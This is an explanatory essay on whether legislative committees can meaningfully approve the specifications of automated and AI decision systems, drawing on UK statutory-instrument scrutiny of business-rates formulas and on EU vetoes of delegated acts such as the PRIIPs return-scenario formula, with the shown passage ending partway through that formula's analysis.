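# Can legislative committees meaningfully approve the specifications of AI decision systems?

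## What a committee is asked to approve, and what would make its approval real

A decision system is software that makes, recommends or ranks decisions about people or physical actions. It may be a fixed formula of a few lines, such as one that turns a month's wages into a benefit payment, or a model whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. The British Supreme Court judge Philip Sales (2024) gives two examples in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*. The Home Office graded visa applications by risk, and the Department for Work and Pensions used an algorithm to choose which benefit claims to investigate. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) report in *The Inscrutable Code* that the British government had used at least 55 automated systems, and that the developers of at least 29 of them remained unknown or undisclosed.

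British ministers and agencies generally introduce AI decision systems without a vote in Parliament. But some laws, in Britain and elsewhere, require the executive to put a formula, a scoring tool or a set of safety principles before legislators, and proposals from 2026 would have the US Congress approve government AI systems. Such a vote can be a real check, but it can also lend a legislature's authority to something that nobody in the room has examined. The difference depends largely on what information members have when they vote.

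### The layers of a specification

A specification sets out what a decision system is for, what it may not do, and the rules, weights and thresholds it uses. The instructions that officials follow and the software are the layers below it. The table shows these layers for an invented system that screens benefit claims for fraud.

| Layer | What it contains | In the invented fraud system |
|---|---|---|
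| Objective | What the system should achieve or maximise | Recover as much money lost to fraud as possible |
| Constraints | Limits that hold whatever the objective | No use of nationality; no payment stops without an official's decision |
| Rules and weights | The factors that count, and how much | A third change of address in a year adds 12 points; a new bank account adds 8 |
| Threshold | The score at which the system treats a case differently | The system flags a claim at 60 points |
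| Operating guidance | Manuals and instructions below the level of law | Investigators write to the claimant before doing anything else |
| Running software | The code and data that process real claims | The current version of the program, with nightly data from the tax office |

Hardly anyone would vote against the first row, but even that row involves a choice. A system built to recover money will pursue a few large claims, while one built to catch the greatest number of fraudsters may pursue many small ones. The lower rows largely determine the system's decisions. For example, a ban on using nationality achieves little if the system gives weight to changes of address and recent immigrants move more often than other people.

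Operating guidance can matter as much as any number. If officials suspend payment as soon as a flag appears, a mistaken flag may leave a family unable to pay its rent, whereas writing to the claimant first would limit the harm to a week of worry. The guidance also often determines how freely an official may use human override, the power to replace the system's result in a particular case.

The running software is the only layer that affects claimants directly, and it can differ from all the others. Someone has to translate the rules into code, and a word in a statute may have a legal meaning other than its ordinary one. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards argue that programmers make these choices at their own discretion, often with little outside input except the vendor's.

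### What a threshold decides

Thresholds are a matter of policy because they affect both how much fraud is caught and how many honest people are investigated. They also look like the most technical part of a specification, so departments can easily present them as a matter for engineers. Suppose, using invented figures, that an office receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, and tests two thresholds with the same data and weights. At the first, the system flags 800 claims and catches 140 frauds, and 660 honest people are investigated. At the second, stricter threshold, it flags 300 claims and catches 90 frauds, and 210 honest people are investigated.

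Moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one catches 50 more frauds but subjects 450 more honest claimants to investigation, or nine for each extra fraud. The looser threshold is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching one more fraud outweighs the harm of nine wrongful investigations. If each extra fraud caught saves £900, each wrongful investigation must do less than £100 of harm, including the investigator's time, any delayed payment and the distress. Statisticians can calculate the ratio, but people accountable to voters should decide how much harm to honest claimants is acceptable to catch one more fraud.

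A single accuracy figure will not settle the question either, because a committee told only that a system is "97 per cent accurate" learns almost nothing about it. The stricter threshold classifies 96.8 per cent of the claims correctly and the looser one 92.8 per cent, but a system that flagged nobody would score 98 per cent, because 9,800 of the 10,000 claims are honest.

Statisticians use two measures instead. Sensitivity is the share of real frauds the system catches (70 per cent at the looser threshold, 45 per cent at the stricter), and specificity is the share of honest claims it does not flag (about 93 and 98 per cent). For a given system, moving the threshold to improve one generally worsens the other. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards Written Evidence* includes a request, in a submission on British policing, that policymakers be open about which of the two a police tool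 favours, so that the choice reflects the public interest.

### Written formulas and learned systems

Even if the committee has every layer down to the last number, what its approval achieves depends on the kind of system. Sales (2025), in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, distinguishes software that follows written "if A, then B" instructions from software that learns what to do from data.

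When a system applies a written formula, approving the text fixes the system's behaviour. Anyone who has the text and a claimant's details can work out the result by hand, and if the software produces a different one, the software is wrong. But a committee can understand exactly how a formula works and still fail to notice how it affects people. The leading British example is *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), a Court of Appeal case about universal credit, the benefit for people on low incomes. Sales recounts that, to make the benefit easy to automate, the regulations were written so that wages counted in the monthly assessment period when the claimant received them, regardless of when the claimant had done the work.

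The problem with this rule is easy to miss on paper. Suppose a claimant's assessment period is the calendar month and their salary arrives on the first. If 1 August falls on a Sunday, the employer pays on Friday 30 July. July then contains two salaries and August none, so the July award falls as though the claimant's earnings had doubled. Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer* describes this effect in the real case, where the system counted income twice in some months and not at all in others. The government defended the rule by arguing that a computer calculating awards for millions of people needed simple inputs. The court held the rule irrational and called it "perverse". Ministers later amended the regulation, as a 2023 Upper Tribunal decision records. The defect had been in the published text from the start, and a year's worth of sample payslips would have exposed it.

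A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written out one by one. Its specification can state an objective, some constraints, a threshold and the kind of data developers may use, but it cannot state how the system will treat each claimant, because that depends on patterns found in training. Two teams could follow the same specification with different data and build systems that decide the same person's claim differently. A team could also retrain its system later and change its behaviour without changing the specification the committee approved.

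Printing the model's internal numbers would not help much, since there may be millions of them. Sales even claims that humans cannot predict the outcome of such programming, however well informed they are. Drawing on work by Jenna Burrell, he distinguishes three reasons why a system may be opaque. If a supplier hides the workings to protect its intellectual property, legislators can demand access in confidence. If only programmers can read the code, legislators can hire programmers. Sometimes, though, the process is too complex for anyone to follow. The best evidence then comes from testing the system on cases where the right answer is known, counting the errors separately for different groups of people, and repeating the tests after each significant change. Researchers already test language models against their specifications in a broadly similar way.

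British judges have treated a lack of such checks as unlawful. In the *Bridges* case, which Sales also discusses, South Wales Police tried out live facial recognition on the public. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the force had breached its equality duty because it had not satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable racial bias. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased.

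The two kinds of system can overlap. An analyst can derive weights from past data and then fix them in a printed table of points. Legislators can read the table as a written formula, and it works as one, but they still need evidence about the data behind the points and how accurate the scores are on new cases.

### Voting on rules that ministers write

Acts of a legislature rarely contain every weight and threshold. Instead, an act gives a minister or an agency the power to fill in the detail. Law made under that power is called secondary legislation, delegated legislation, regulations or rules. In the United Kingdom it usually takes the form of a statutory instrument. The European Union has a similar form, the delegated act, which the European Commission makes and the European Parliament or the Council of member governments can block by objecting. According to the Institute for Government's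 *Secondary legislation*, the British Parliament cannot usually amend an instrument, so members who like a formula but object to its threshold must accept or reject both.

About three quarters of British instruments follow the negative procedure. The minister signs the instrument and lays it before Parliament, and it becomes or stays law unless either House votes it down within a set period, usually 40 days, so Parliament's inaction counts as consent. Any member of the House of Commons may propose to annul an instrument, but the government does not have to find time for a debate. Members of the House of Lords are more likely to get one.

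Most of the rest follow the affirmative procedure and need approval from both Houses, or from the Commons alone on financial matters. Under an urgent version, the instrument takes effect at once but lapses if it is not approved in time, usually within 28 or 40 days. Under the slower "super-affirmative" procedure, the minister first presents a proposal, committees can recommend changes, and the minister can revise it before Parliament votes. Parliament very rarely rejects an instrument outright under the ordinary procedures.

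These procedures determine who votes and when, but they don't ensure that anyone has studied the content. At Westminster, different committees examine different aspects of it. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments looks mainly at technical quality, such as whether the drafting is sound. A universal credit formula could meet its standards and still count two salaries in July. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee examines policy, and may report that an instrument achieves its aim imperfectly or that the explanation provided with it is inadequate. The Commons has no equivalent. Only the two chambers can stop an instrument, and their members vote on many that they had no part in examining. When a minister says that Parliament approved a formula, it helps to know which of these bodies examined it and what they checked.

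### Whether code belongs before legislators

Systems that never take the form of an instrument escape even this. The legal scholar Andrew Le Sueur examined what automated decision-making means for Parliament in *Robot Government* (2016), well before the present wave of AI. The best-known argument for involving Parliament is that decision code works as law and so should go before lawmakers. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards develop this argument in detail, and cite Le Sueur on whether Parliament is up to the task.

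They argue that code, like a statute, lays down rules that regulate people's lives, and that turning a legal rule into a program involves policy choices. A bill, however, is published in draft, and the debates on it record why its drafters chose one rule over another. Code usually leaves no such record, and the public may learn what the policy was only after the software has harmed someone. They conclude that if the choices inside a program bind people as legislation does, Parliament's lack of any chance to inspect the program before it goes into use is a democratic deficit.

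Sales (2021), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law*, gives a further reason for early scrutiny. Officials and judges can bend a written rule when it produces an absurd result in an unforeseen case, but they can't bend code in the same way. He borrows a comparison from the writer Richard Susskind, who notes that a person playing patience with real cards can break the rules, while a person playing on a computer can't. If nobody can soften a rule when it is applied, more of the scrutiny has to happen while the rule is being designed. The lawyers Maxwell and Tomlinson hold that the government's automated systems should in principle be as open as its laws. They point to a 2010 ruling that required a London council to publish and explain the mathematical tool it used to calculate personal care budgets.

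This argument makes a good case that someone with democratic authority should see the choices inside the code, but it does not follow that a parliamentary vote will reveal them. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards themselves doubt that Parliament can do the job at present, given its crowded timetable and governments' hold over their own members. They propose impact assessments before deployment and audits of algorithms for use in court. Sales thinks legislators are unlikely to have the technical expertise and would create an expert commission to review systems on behalf of Parliament, the courts and the public. Coding technicians would staff it, with lawyers and ethicists to assist them.

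A careless approval could also leave claimants worse off than no approval, if it made courts more reluctant to examine the system later. British courts may not question proceedings in Parliament, and Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards warn that if Parliament took on the scrutiny of these systems, judges might find it harder to examine how their designers built them. *Johnson* only partly eases this concern: the universal credit rule was secondary legislation, and the judges still held it irrational.

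### Five questions to put to every case

The answers to five factual questions mostly determine whether a particular approval was real oversight. Some questions matter more than others, since a committee that never saw the operative rules cannot make up for that with time or staff.

1. *Did the committee see the rules that actually decide cases?* In the fraud example this means the weights, the threshold and the guidance on what happens after a flag. The objective and a list of principles would not be enough. For a learned system the committee needs to know which version it is approving and what data went into it.

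2. *Did it see evidence of the effects on people?* For a written formula, worked examples will often do, provided that someone has picked awkward cases such as the worker whose payday falls on a Sunday. A learned system needs test results, with error rates for the groups most likely to suffer from mistakes.

3. *Did it have time and expert help?* Members need someone on their own side who can read the material and say what is missing from it. The department that wants the system is a poor substitute. Sales concedes that proper scrutiny will not be cheap.

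4. *Could it refuse or change the specification at a bearable cost?* A committee that can only accept or reject a whole package will usually accept it, above all if rejection would stop payments to people who depend on them. The urgent affirmative procedure makes this worse, because the system may already be running when the vote comes. The super-affirmative procedure helps, since members can ask for a different threshold without bringing down everything else.

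5. *Did later changes come back to it?* Departments revise guidance, suppliers update software and developers retrain models, so the system in use three years on may share little with the one that the committee saw. Sales proposes a review of results after a set period of operation. Another device is an expiry date, which forces the executive to return for fresh approval. Neudorf, in *Submission No. 5*, to the legislature of Australia's Northern Territory, recommends expiry dates for delegated legislation in general, on the ground that they bring each instrument back for periodic review, and accepts that the work takes resources. An expiry date on a regulation does nothing, however, about a threshold that a department keeps in a manual.

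## How the British Parliament examines complex statutory instruments

Business rates are a tax on shops, offices, pubs and other non-domestic properties in England. Councils calculate each bill by formula and automatically apply relief for sudden increases. In January 2026 Parliament approved a new set of these formulas, the Draft Non-Domestic Rating (Chargeable Amounts) (England) Regulations 2026, under the affirmative procedure, which required both Houses to vote. Members had the text of the rules, including the numbers.

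### The path of a draft instrument

The government laid the draft before Parliament on 15 December 2025, and a minister signed it into law 45 days later. The table shows its progress through the stages listed in UK Parliament's *Non-Domestic Rating (Chargeable Amounts) (England) Regulations 2026 Work package*.

| Stage | What members examine | What they may not do | The business-rates draft |
|---|---|---|---|
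| Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee | Policy, and the explanation supplied with the draft | Stop or amend the draft | 13 January: an information paragraph |
| Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments | Legal form | Judge the policy; stop or amend the draft | 14 January: nothing to report |
| Commons Delegated Legislation Committee | Anything within the scope of the draft | Stop or amend the draft | 21 January: 32 minutes, then 11 votes to 4 |
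| House of Commons | Nothing further, since the question is put without debate | Amend the draft | 26 January: approved without a vote |
| House of Lords | The whole draft, in debate | Amend the draft | 28 January sitting: approved after midnight |

The Joint Committee has seven members from each House and usually meets weekly. It can report an instrument for faulty drafting, for unjustifiable delay, or because the minister may have lacked the power to make it. The Lords committee can draw an instrument to the "special attention" of the House or, more mildly, publish a paragraph of information about it. It published such a paragraph about the business-rates formulas in the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *47th Report* (2026). A week later, the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *48th Report* (2026) drew special attention to a companion instrument on the tax rates.

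MPs form a new Delegated Legislation Committee for each instrument, and it debates a motion that it "has considered" the text. UK Parliament's *Question put on motion to consider the instrument* explains that the instrument can proceed to its next stage even if the committee votes the motion down. Karl Turner, who chaired the business-rates committee, reminded members of this just before they voted. The binding vote comes later, in the full House. TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2026) records that MPs approved the business-rates regulations "forthwith", meaning at once and without debate.

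No one can change a number in an instrument at any stage, except under a few acts such as the Census Act 1920, under which the Commons considered an amendment to a census order in 1975. *The Legislative Process*, a 2018 report by the House of Lords Constitution Committee, collects the arguments over whether to allow amendments generally. Lord Newby told the committee that without amendments the process was "a pretty fair charade". David Lidington, then a minister, replied that amendments would blur the line between secondary legislation and bills, and Baroness Smith of Basildon feared that members would rerun arguments over the parent act. Colin Reid, a law professor, suggested a narrower power to correct flaws that scrutiny had exposed. The committee did not propose a power to amend, but asked ministers to withdraw faulty instruments and lay better ones. It warned that without a real risk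 of defeat for instruments, Parliament was doing little more than "rubber-stamping".

Lidington's worry is somewhat justified for an instrument that sets out a whole policy, but much less so for a threshold. A member who wants to lower a cap from 15 to 12 per cent is not reopening the act, and the department could recalculate the cost in an afternoon.

### How often Parliament rejects an instrument

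*The Legislative Process* reports that ministers and agencies made between 3,000 and 3,500 instruments in an average year from the early 1990s to 2015, about 1,200 of them subject to parliamentary scrutiny. The total then fell to just over 1,200 in both 2016 and 2017. The instruments had been getting longer, together filling 6,550 pages in 1990 and 11,888 in 2009, the last year with a page count. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments examined 1,324 instruments in the 2024–26 session, according to its *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*.

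The usual figure for rejections comes from the Hansard Society, a parliamentary research body, which counted 16 between 1950 and 2014 (11 by the Commons and five by the Lords) out of more than 169,000 instruments. That is about one in 10,000, but the total seems to include the many instruments that never come before Parliament. If only 40 per cent of instruments did, the rate would be nearer one in 4,000. Either way, an MP could serve a whole career without seeing the Commons reject one. *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* (Fox and Fowler, 2021) reports that MPs had annulled only six signed instruments under the negative procedure since the Statutory Instruments Act of 1946, four in 1951, one in 1953 and the last in 1979.

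Objecting is hard partly because the government controls the Commons timetable. In the 2019–21 session ministers laid 904 signed instruments under the negative procedure. MPs put down motions against 13 and debated eight of those, five after the 40-day period for annulment had expired. The Lords, where time is easier to get, debated motions on 16.

Affirmative instruments always get a debate if members want one, but it can be very short. Vangimalla and West (2022), in *Living on a prayer (motion)*, measured the length of every debate on secondary legislation in the same session. They found that 37 Commons debates and seven Lords debates on affirmative instruments lasted ten minutes or less. They give no totals, so we can't calculate percentages, but the median debate on an affirmative instrument took 20 minutes in the Commons and 46 in the Lords. For negative instruments, the medians were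 70 minutes in the Commons and 76 in the Lords. Vangimalla and West suggest that members give more meaningful scrutiny to instruments they choose to debate than to those the rules oblige them to debate. Some of the shortest debates no doubt concerned matters that nobody disputed. The committee debate on the business-rates draft lasted 32 minutes, 12 minutes longer than the Commons median for affirmative instruments.

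In April 2026 the Lords Procedure and Privileges Committee also recommended a trial of time limits, under which debates on secondary legislation in the Chamber would last at most 60 minutes, or 90 minutes or more in exceptional circumstances. The plan includes an extra sitting of up to three hours on Tuesday mornings for secondary legislation alone, and a review in spring 2027. In the exchange that followed, reported in Westminster Brief's *Procedure and Privileges Committee* (2026), the chair of the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee welcomed the extra sitting. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle objected that the limit could shut down debate on important issues, and recalled that a debate on the ban on the group Palestine Action had run for three or four hours. A 60-minute limit would not affect a debate of the median length in 2019–21, but it would constrain debates on contested instruments,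 where members are most likely to go through the detail.

### What the business-rates formulas do

A property's rateable value is an estimate of what it would cost to rent for a year. The basic bill is that value multiplied by a tax rate, called the multiplier. On 1 April 2026, new values took effect for all 2 million non-domestic properties in England. *The Non-Domestic Rating (Chargeable Amounts) (England) Regulations 2026* (2026) limit how fast a bill may rise as a result. The printed edition, published by TSO, is 40 pages long.

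The core of the scheme is much shorter than that. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Confirmation of Budget package and the Non-Domestic Rating Multipliers for 2026/2027* (2025), a letter to council finance officers, defines three quantities for the first year:

- Base liability = old rateable value × old multiplier.
- Notional chargeable amount = new rateable value × (new multiplier + 0.01). The extra 0.01 is a supplement of 1p in the pound, for one year, that helps pay for the relief.
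- Appropriate fraction = X ÷ 100 × Q. X is 105 for small properties, 115 for medium ones and 130 for large ones. Q is 1 in the first year and afterwards follows the change in the small business multiplier, which broadly tracks inflation.

The council multiplies the base liability by the appropriate fraction to get a ceiling. The business pays the ceiling or the notional amount, whichever is lower. In the second year, the first year's ceiling becomes the new base, and X takes a new value. The ministry kept this structure from the previous scheme, set out in *The Non-Domestic Rating (Chargeable Amounts) (England) Regulations 2022* (2022). It also kept the size bands, so a property outside London is small if its rateable value is £20,000 or less.

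Two hypothetical offices outside London show how the bands work. Each had a base liability of £6,000 last year. One now has a rateable value of £20,000 and the other £20,100, and both pay the small business multiplier of 43.2p plus the 1p supplement.

| | Office valued at £20,000 | Office valued at £20,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full bill in the first year | £8,840 | £8,884 |
| Cap on the increase, first year | 5% | 15% |
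| Bill after the cap, first year | £6,300 | £6,900 |
| Cap on the increase, second year | 10% | 25% |
| Bill after the cap, second year, ignoring inflation | £6,930 | £8,625 |

An extra £100 of rateable value costs the second office £600 in the first year and £1,695 in the second. There may be a good case for this, since any scheme with size bands has a threshold somewhere, and a sliding scale would be harder to explain to ratepayers. But the step is a choice that leaves some ratepayers better off and others worse off, and a member could have found it by hand in ten minutes.

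The draft also changed the formula. Earlier schemes calculated the cap as though every business paid the small business multiplier, then added the full difference between that multiplier and the national one. The 2026 scheme brings all five new multipliers under the cap.

### What members asked about them

The committee met from 14:30 to 15:02 on 21 January, using 32 of its 90 available minutes. The transcript, Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 21st January 2026* (2026), shows 16 members present besides the chair, seven of whom spoke. Samantha Dixon, the minister, described the caps and their cost, about £3.2 billion over three years, but did not mention the change to the multipliers. The rest of the debate was mostly about pubs, high streets and national insurance, and Turner asked members to keep strictly to the draft regulations.

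Members asked reasonable questions about effects, but nobody asked about the bands, the value of X or the step at £20,000. David Simmonds, for the Conservatives, asked what councils would gain overall and what assessment the department had made of the impact on high streets. Dixon replied that the revaluation should be as neutral for councils as possible and promised to write to him with more information. Zöe Franklin, a Liberal Democrat, complained that the government had not published figures for each sector, although the agency that values property had confirmed that it shared such figures with the Treasury. Without them, she said, members could hardly tell what the revaluation meant for their constituencies.

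Lewis Cocking came closest to testing the rules. He told the committee that the bill for the Farmers Boy, a pub in his constituency, was rising from £4,000 to £8,000, and that every high-street business he had met faced a significant increase, even with the relief. Under the rules in the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government letter, a pub that had paid £4,000 after the old 40 per cent hospitality relief, and was now losing that relief, should generally have owed no more than £4,800 in the first year. Perhaps the £8,000 left out the new relief or covered a later year, or perhaps the pub did not qualify. It would have been useful to know which before the vote, but Dixon restated the general caps and no one applied them to the pub's figures.

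The £4,800 limit was not in the draft. It belongs to a separate relief for small businesses, which the ministry delivers through guidance to councils, as Dixon explained in her opening speech. So for the pubs that dominated the debate, the most important rule was in a document that nobody would vote on. On 27 January, the day after the Commons approved the regulations, the government announced a further 15 per cent relief for pubs and live music venues, which also came as guidance.

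Rejecting the draft would also have hurt the people its critics wanted to help. Peter Lamb, a former council leader, warned that a vote against it was a vote for higher bills, because it was "the only proposal on the table". Franklin accepted this and abstained. The vote numbers match the party numbers in the room, 11 Labour members and four Conservatives. Lamb, who was standing in for a colleague, said he was pleased to know something about the subject for once, though colleagues had advised him not to let the whips, who organise the party's votes, hear him say so.

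The Lords debate opened at 12.07 am and had three speakers. Westminster Brief's *Non-Domestic Rating (Chargeable Amounts) (England) Regulations 2026* (2026) shows that the minister mentioned the change to the multipliers only briefly, at the end of her opening speech. In response to a complaint that the department had not consulted the public, she said it had last done so in 2022, when the previous government decided to stop routinely consulting on each new scheme. Lord Stoneham repeated the request for figures by sector. Lord Jamieson had tabled an amendment expressing regret at the regulations, though it would have had no legal effect. He withdrew it because of the late hour and said the subject had not had the debate it deserved.

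This examination was well attended and fairly lively compared with those of most secondary legislation, and several speakers knew a great deal about business rates. They spent the time arguing about the size of the tax, the issue their constituents had written to them about. Checking a formula would have required someone to prepare worked cases beforehand, which is not the job of either scrutiny committee.

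### The 2026 regulations on a code of practice for AI

Parliament gave less scrutiny to an instrument that deals directly with automated decisions. This short set of regulations under the Data Protection Act 2018 requires the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, to write a code on the use of personal data in AI and automated decision-making. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added the power to require such a code to the 2018 Act, as Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* explains. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) advises organisations that are subject to British data protection law and use AI or automated tools to make or support decisions about people to start assessing those tools now, including any bought from a supplier.

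The regulations followed the negative procedure, so they needed no vote. According to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*, the minister made them on 16 April 2026, laid them on 21 April and brought them into force on 12 May. UK Parliament's *Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* records that the Lords scrutiny committee considered them on 19 May and the Joint Committee on 20 May. By then they had been in force for a week, although members could still have moved to annul them. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *2nd Report* (2026) covered them in an information paragraph and drew special attention only to other instruments, including one on permits for self-driving passenger services.

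In fairness, the regulations contained little to examine. The printed instrument, TSO's *Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2026), is four pages long. On the day it was laid, the minister wrote to the Commons science committee (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data*, 2026). A summary of the letter by Beyond the Vote (2026) describes the code as non-binding guidance, with its content left largely to the regulator and AI left undefined so that the regulator can keep up with the technology. That is a sensible reason for flexibility, but it also means that a vote on these regulations, had there been one, would have approved an instruction to write rules before any rule existed on how a system should treat people.

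### Influence before the vote

Fox and Fowler note that ministers answer criticism of these procedures by saying that the safeguards are sufficient. The rejection figures alone do not disprove this. If a committee's lawyers find a mistake and the department corrects it, the mistake is no longer a reason to reject the instrument, so a perfect system of scrutiny might produce no rejections.

Departments routinely send affirmative drafts to the lawyers of the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments before laying them, so that they can correct problems in private. In the 2024–26 session the committee reported 138 of the 1,324 instruments it considered, about 10 per cent. Only one of the 138 was a draft under the affirmative procedure, and the rest had followed the negative procedure or none. One would expect this pattern if the early check works. The government told the committee that it had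 asked departments to review their quality checks, paying particular attention to the instruments that the committee had reported.

Parliament influences policy less often, but it does happen. In 2015 the Lords voted to delay regulations cutting tax credits, a benefit for working families, until the government produced an independent analysis and a plan to protect people who would lose money. Ministers later abandoned the cuts. Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill*, a private member's bill, would give the Lords a standing power to withhold approval in this way. The Brexit legislation of 2018 let committees in both Houses recommend that an instrument move from the negative to the affirmative procedure. By mid-November 2018 the government had accepted ten recommendations and refused none, although many concerned the same instruments.

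The departmental returns support the claim that the Joint Committee has quiet influence, but only over the legal form of instruments. Its most common grounds were failure to follow proper legislative practice (52 instances), defective drafting (49), a need for explanation (26) and doubt about the minister's powers (21). None of these concerns how a rule affects the people subject to it, because the committee's terms of reference do not allow it to consider that. The returns also omit the number of drafts that departments corrected after a private query, which is the figure most needed to support the claim. The committee does not catch every drafting mistake before the rules take effect. Garden Court Chambers, a group of barristers, told the Constitution Committee that the Joint Committee identified an error in the 2016 rules on eligibility for housing a fortnight after they had come into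 force.

A department's clean record can mean little. The Department for Work and Pensions had 3 of its 69 instruments reported, or just one if requests for explanation are left out, while the Ministry of Defence had 8 of 22. The Department for Work and Pensions drafts its regulations very well by this measure, yet it made the universal credit rule that the Court of Appeal called perverse. The Joint Committee also passed the business-rates draft without comment, and rightly, because a jump of £600 at a rateable value of £20,000 is not a drafting error.

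## The European Parliament rejects an investment formula and lets a border-profiling rule pass

British ministers usually command a majority in the House that votes on their instruments, but the European Commission has no such majority in the European Parliament. Members can therefore reject its delegated acts without damaging a government they support. In 2016 they rejected a formula for investment information sheets by 602 votes to 4. Five years later Parliament had the same power over a decision about profiling travellers at the EU's borders, but it raised no objection.

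### How an objection works, and how often Parliament makes one

The Commission sends each delegated act to Parliament and to the Council of member governments at the same time, and either can stop it on any ground. The law that gave the Commission its power sets the time limit for objecting, often two months with a possible extension. *Overriding the European Commission's rulemaking* (Kaeding, 2017) gives four months as the normal maximum. If neither body objects in time, the act enters into force, as under the British negative procedure.

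In Parliament an objection needs an absolute majority, meaning more than half of all members, not just of those voting. Parliament had 751 members in 2016, so blocking an act took 376 votes, and being absent had the same effect as voting against the objection. The Council needs a qualified majority, including governments that represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. As at Westminster, neither body can amend the text, although a committee can tell the Commission in its resolution what to change.

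Many acts pass with no debate in the full Parliament. A committee can recommend that Parliament declare early that it has no objection to an act, and the chamber approves the recommendation by not opposing it. The European Parliament's *Делегирани актове* (2024), the Bulgarian edition of a sitting record, records this procedure for one act that the civil liberties committee had cleared. The president read a four-sentence announcement, and the recommendation would stand unless a political group or a minimum number of members objected within 24 hours.

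Kaeding and Stack counted vetoes from 2006, when Parliament and the Council first gained such a power under an older procedure, to 2016. Parliament vetoed 13 measures, including five delegated acts, and the Council vetoed 14, including two delegated acts. Kaeding later extended the count of delegated acts to April 2017. By then, Parliament had vetoed six of the 545 and the Council two. Members of Parliament had tried to block another 27, but 16 of those attempts failed in committee and 11 in the full Parliament.

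Six in 545 is about one in 90, whereas Westminster rejects one instrument in several thousand. The comparison is rough because British instruments include much routine business, but the lack of a government majority in the European Parliament probably explains part of the gap.

Parliament has continued to use its veto. HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 111(3)* (2024) records that Parliament voted by 388 to 188, with 47 abstentions, to block a definition of "engineered nanomaterials" in food. According to Parltrack, a website that tracks Parliament's procedures, the dispute was over what share of particles must be nano-sized for the definition to apply. The Commission had proposed 50 per cent, while the European Food Safety Authority had recommended considering a lower figure for food, such as 10 per cent.

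Kaeding and Stack argue that these small numbers understate the power of the veto. Objecting is hard for members, who have to master a technical text and build a majority within weeks. The Commission has weak democratic credentials and wants to avoid a public defeat by an elected body. Both sides therefore have reason to settle privately, and a member who can credibly threaten a veto may get a text changed without using it. The US Congress also seldom used a similar veto, which it had for nearly 50 years until the Supreme Court held it unconstitutional in 1983.

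Kaeding describes two European cases, one about animal testing and the other about seatbelts for children in aeroplanes, in which a committee drafted an objection and withdrew it after the Commission indicated that it would take the committee's demands into account in a later revision. He also reports that Parliament's economic affairs committee publicly discusses one or two delegated acts about once a month, chosen by the political groups, and that interested members intervene while drafts are still under negotiation. He calls the veto the "nuclear weapon" that gives these interventions their weight.

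The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Two withdrawn objections do not show how often the Commission gives way, and Kaeding concedes that this kind of influence is notoriously hard to observe. An inattentive committee would also issue very few vetoes. Kaeding and Stack caution that private bargaining may make it easier for interest groups to win concessions by lobbying individual members out of public view.

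### The formula on the investment sheets

Packaged retail and insurance-based investment products, or PRIIPs, are investments, such as funds and insurance policies, whose value depends on the markets. A 2014 EU law requires the firms that make them to produce a key information document of at most three A4 pages for ordinary savers. Part of the document uses a set formula to show what the buyer might get back. The formula makes no decision about any person, so it is a decision system only in a loose sense. But every firm had to apply it as written, and members of Parliament were given the full formula.

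The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) required three scenarios. The unfavourable scenario is the result the product should fall below only one time in ten (the 10th percentile). The moderate scenario is the middle result, and the favourable scenario is the result the product should beat only one time in ten.

To calculate them for an ordinary fund, a firm takes its prices over the past five years and works out the return in each period as a natural logarithm, so that returns add up over time. Two figures do most of the work: the average yearly return, *m*, and the volatility, *s*, which measures how widely returns vary from year to year. Leaving out some smaller corrections, the projected return over a holding period of *T* years is

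*m* × *T* + *z* × *s* × √*T*

where *z* is −1.28 in the unfavourable scenario, 0 in the moderate one and +1.28 in the favourable one. These values come from the bell curve, on which one result in ten lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below the average. Raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the projected return gives the final value of each euro invested.

The formula's weakness is that *m*, the average return over the last five years, is also used as the expected future return. The table shows the results for an invented fund with a volatility of 10 per cent and a buyer who invests €10,000 for five years. Only the fund's recent average return differs between the rows.

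| Average yearly return in the last five years | Unfavourable | Moderate | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | €11,200 | €14,900 | €19,900 |
| 2% | €8,300 | €11,100 | €14,700 |
| −4% | €6,100 | €8,200 | €10,900 |

After five good years, the sheet would show buyers a gain of €1,200 even in the unfavourable scenario. A longer holding period makes this worse, because the expected gain grows in proportion to *T* while the allowance for bad luck grows only with the square root of *T*. With the figures in the top row, the unfavourable scenario shows a profit for any holding period longer than about two and a half years.

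Five years is also too short to measure an average return reliably. With a volatility of 10 per cent, the standard error of the average is about 4.5 percentage points, so the true average could easily be 3 per cent when the measured one is 8 per cent. Using more frequent prices hardly helps, because the precision depends on the number of years. If the formula had allowed for this uncertainty, the unfavourable result in the top row would have been a little under €10,000, a small loss.

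A product that loses money in the long run could look even better than this. For example, a product might gain 5 per cent a year for seven years, with little variation, then fall by 40 per cent in the eighth and repeat this cycle. Over a full cycle, it would turn €10,000 into about €8,400. But at the end of the fifth, sixth and seventh years, the previous five years would contain no crash, so a sheet written then, assuming a volatility of 2 per cent, would show about €12,000 in the unfavourable scenario. Anyone who bought the product because of that sheet and held it for five years would go through the crash and end up with about €7,300.

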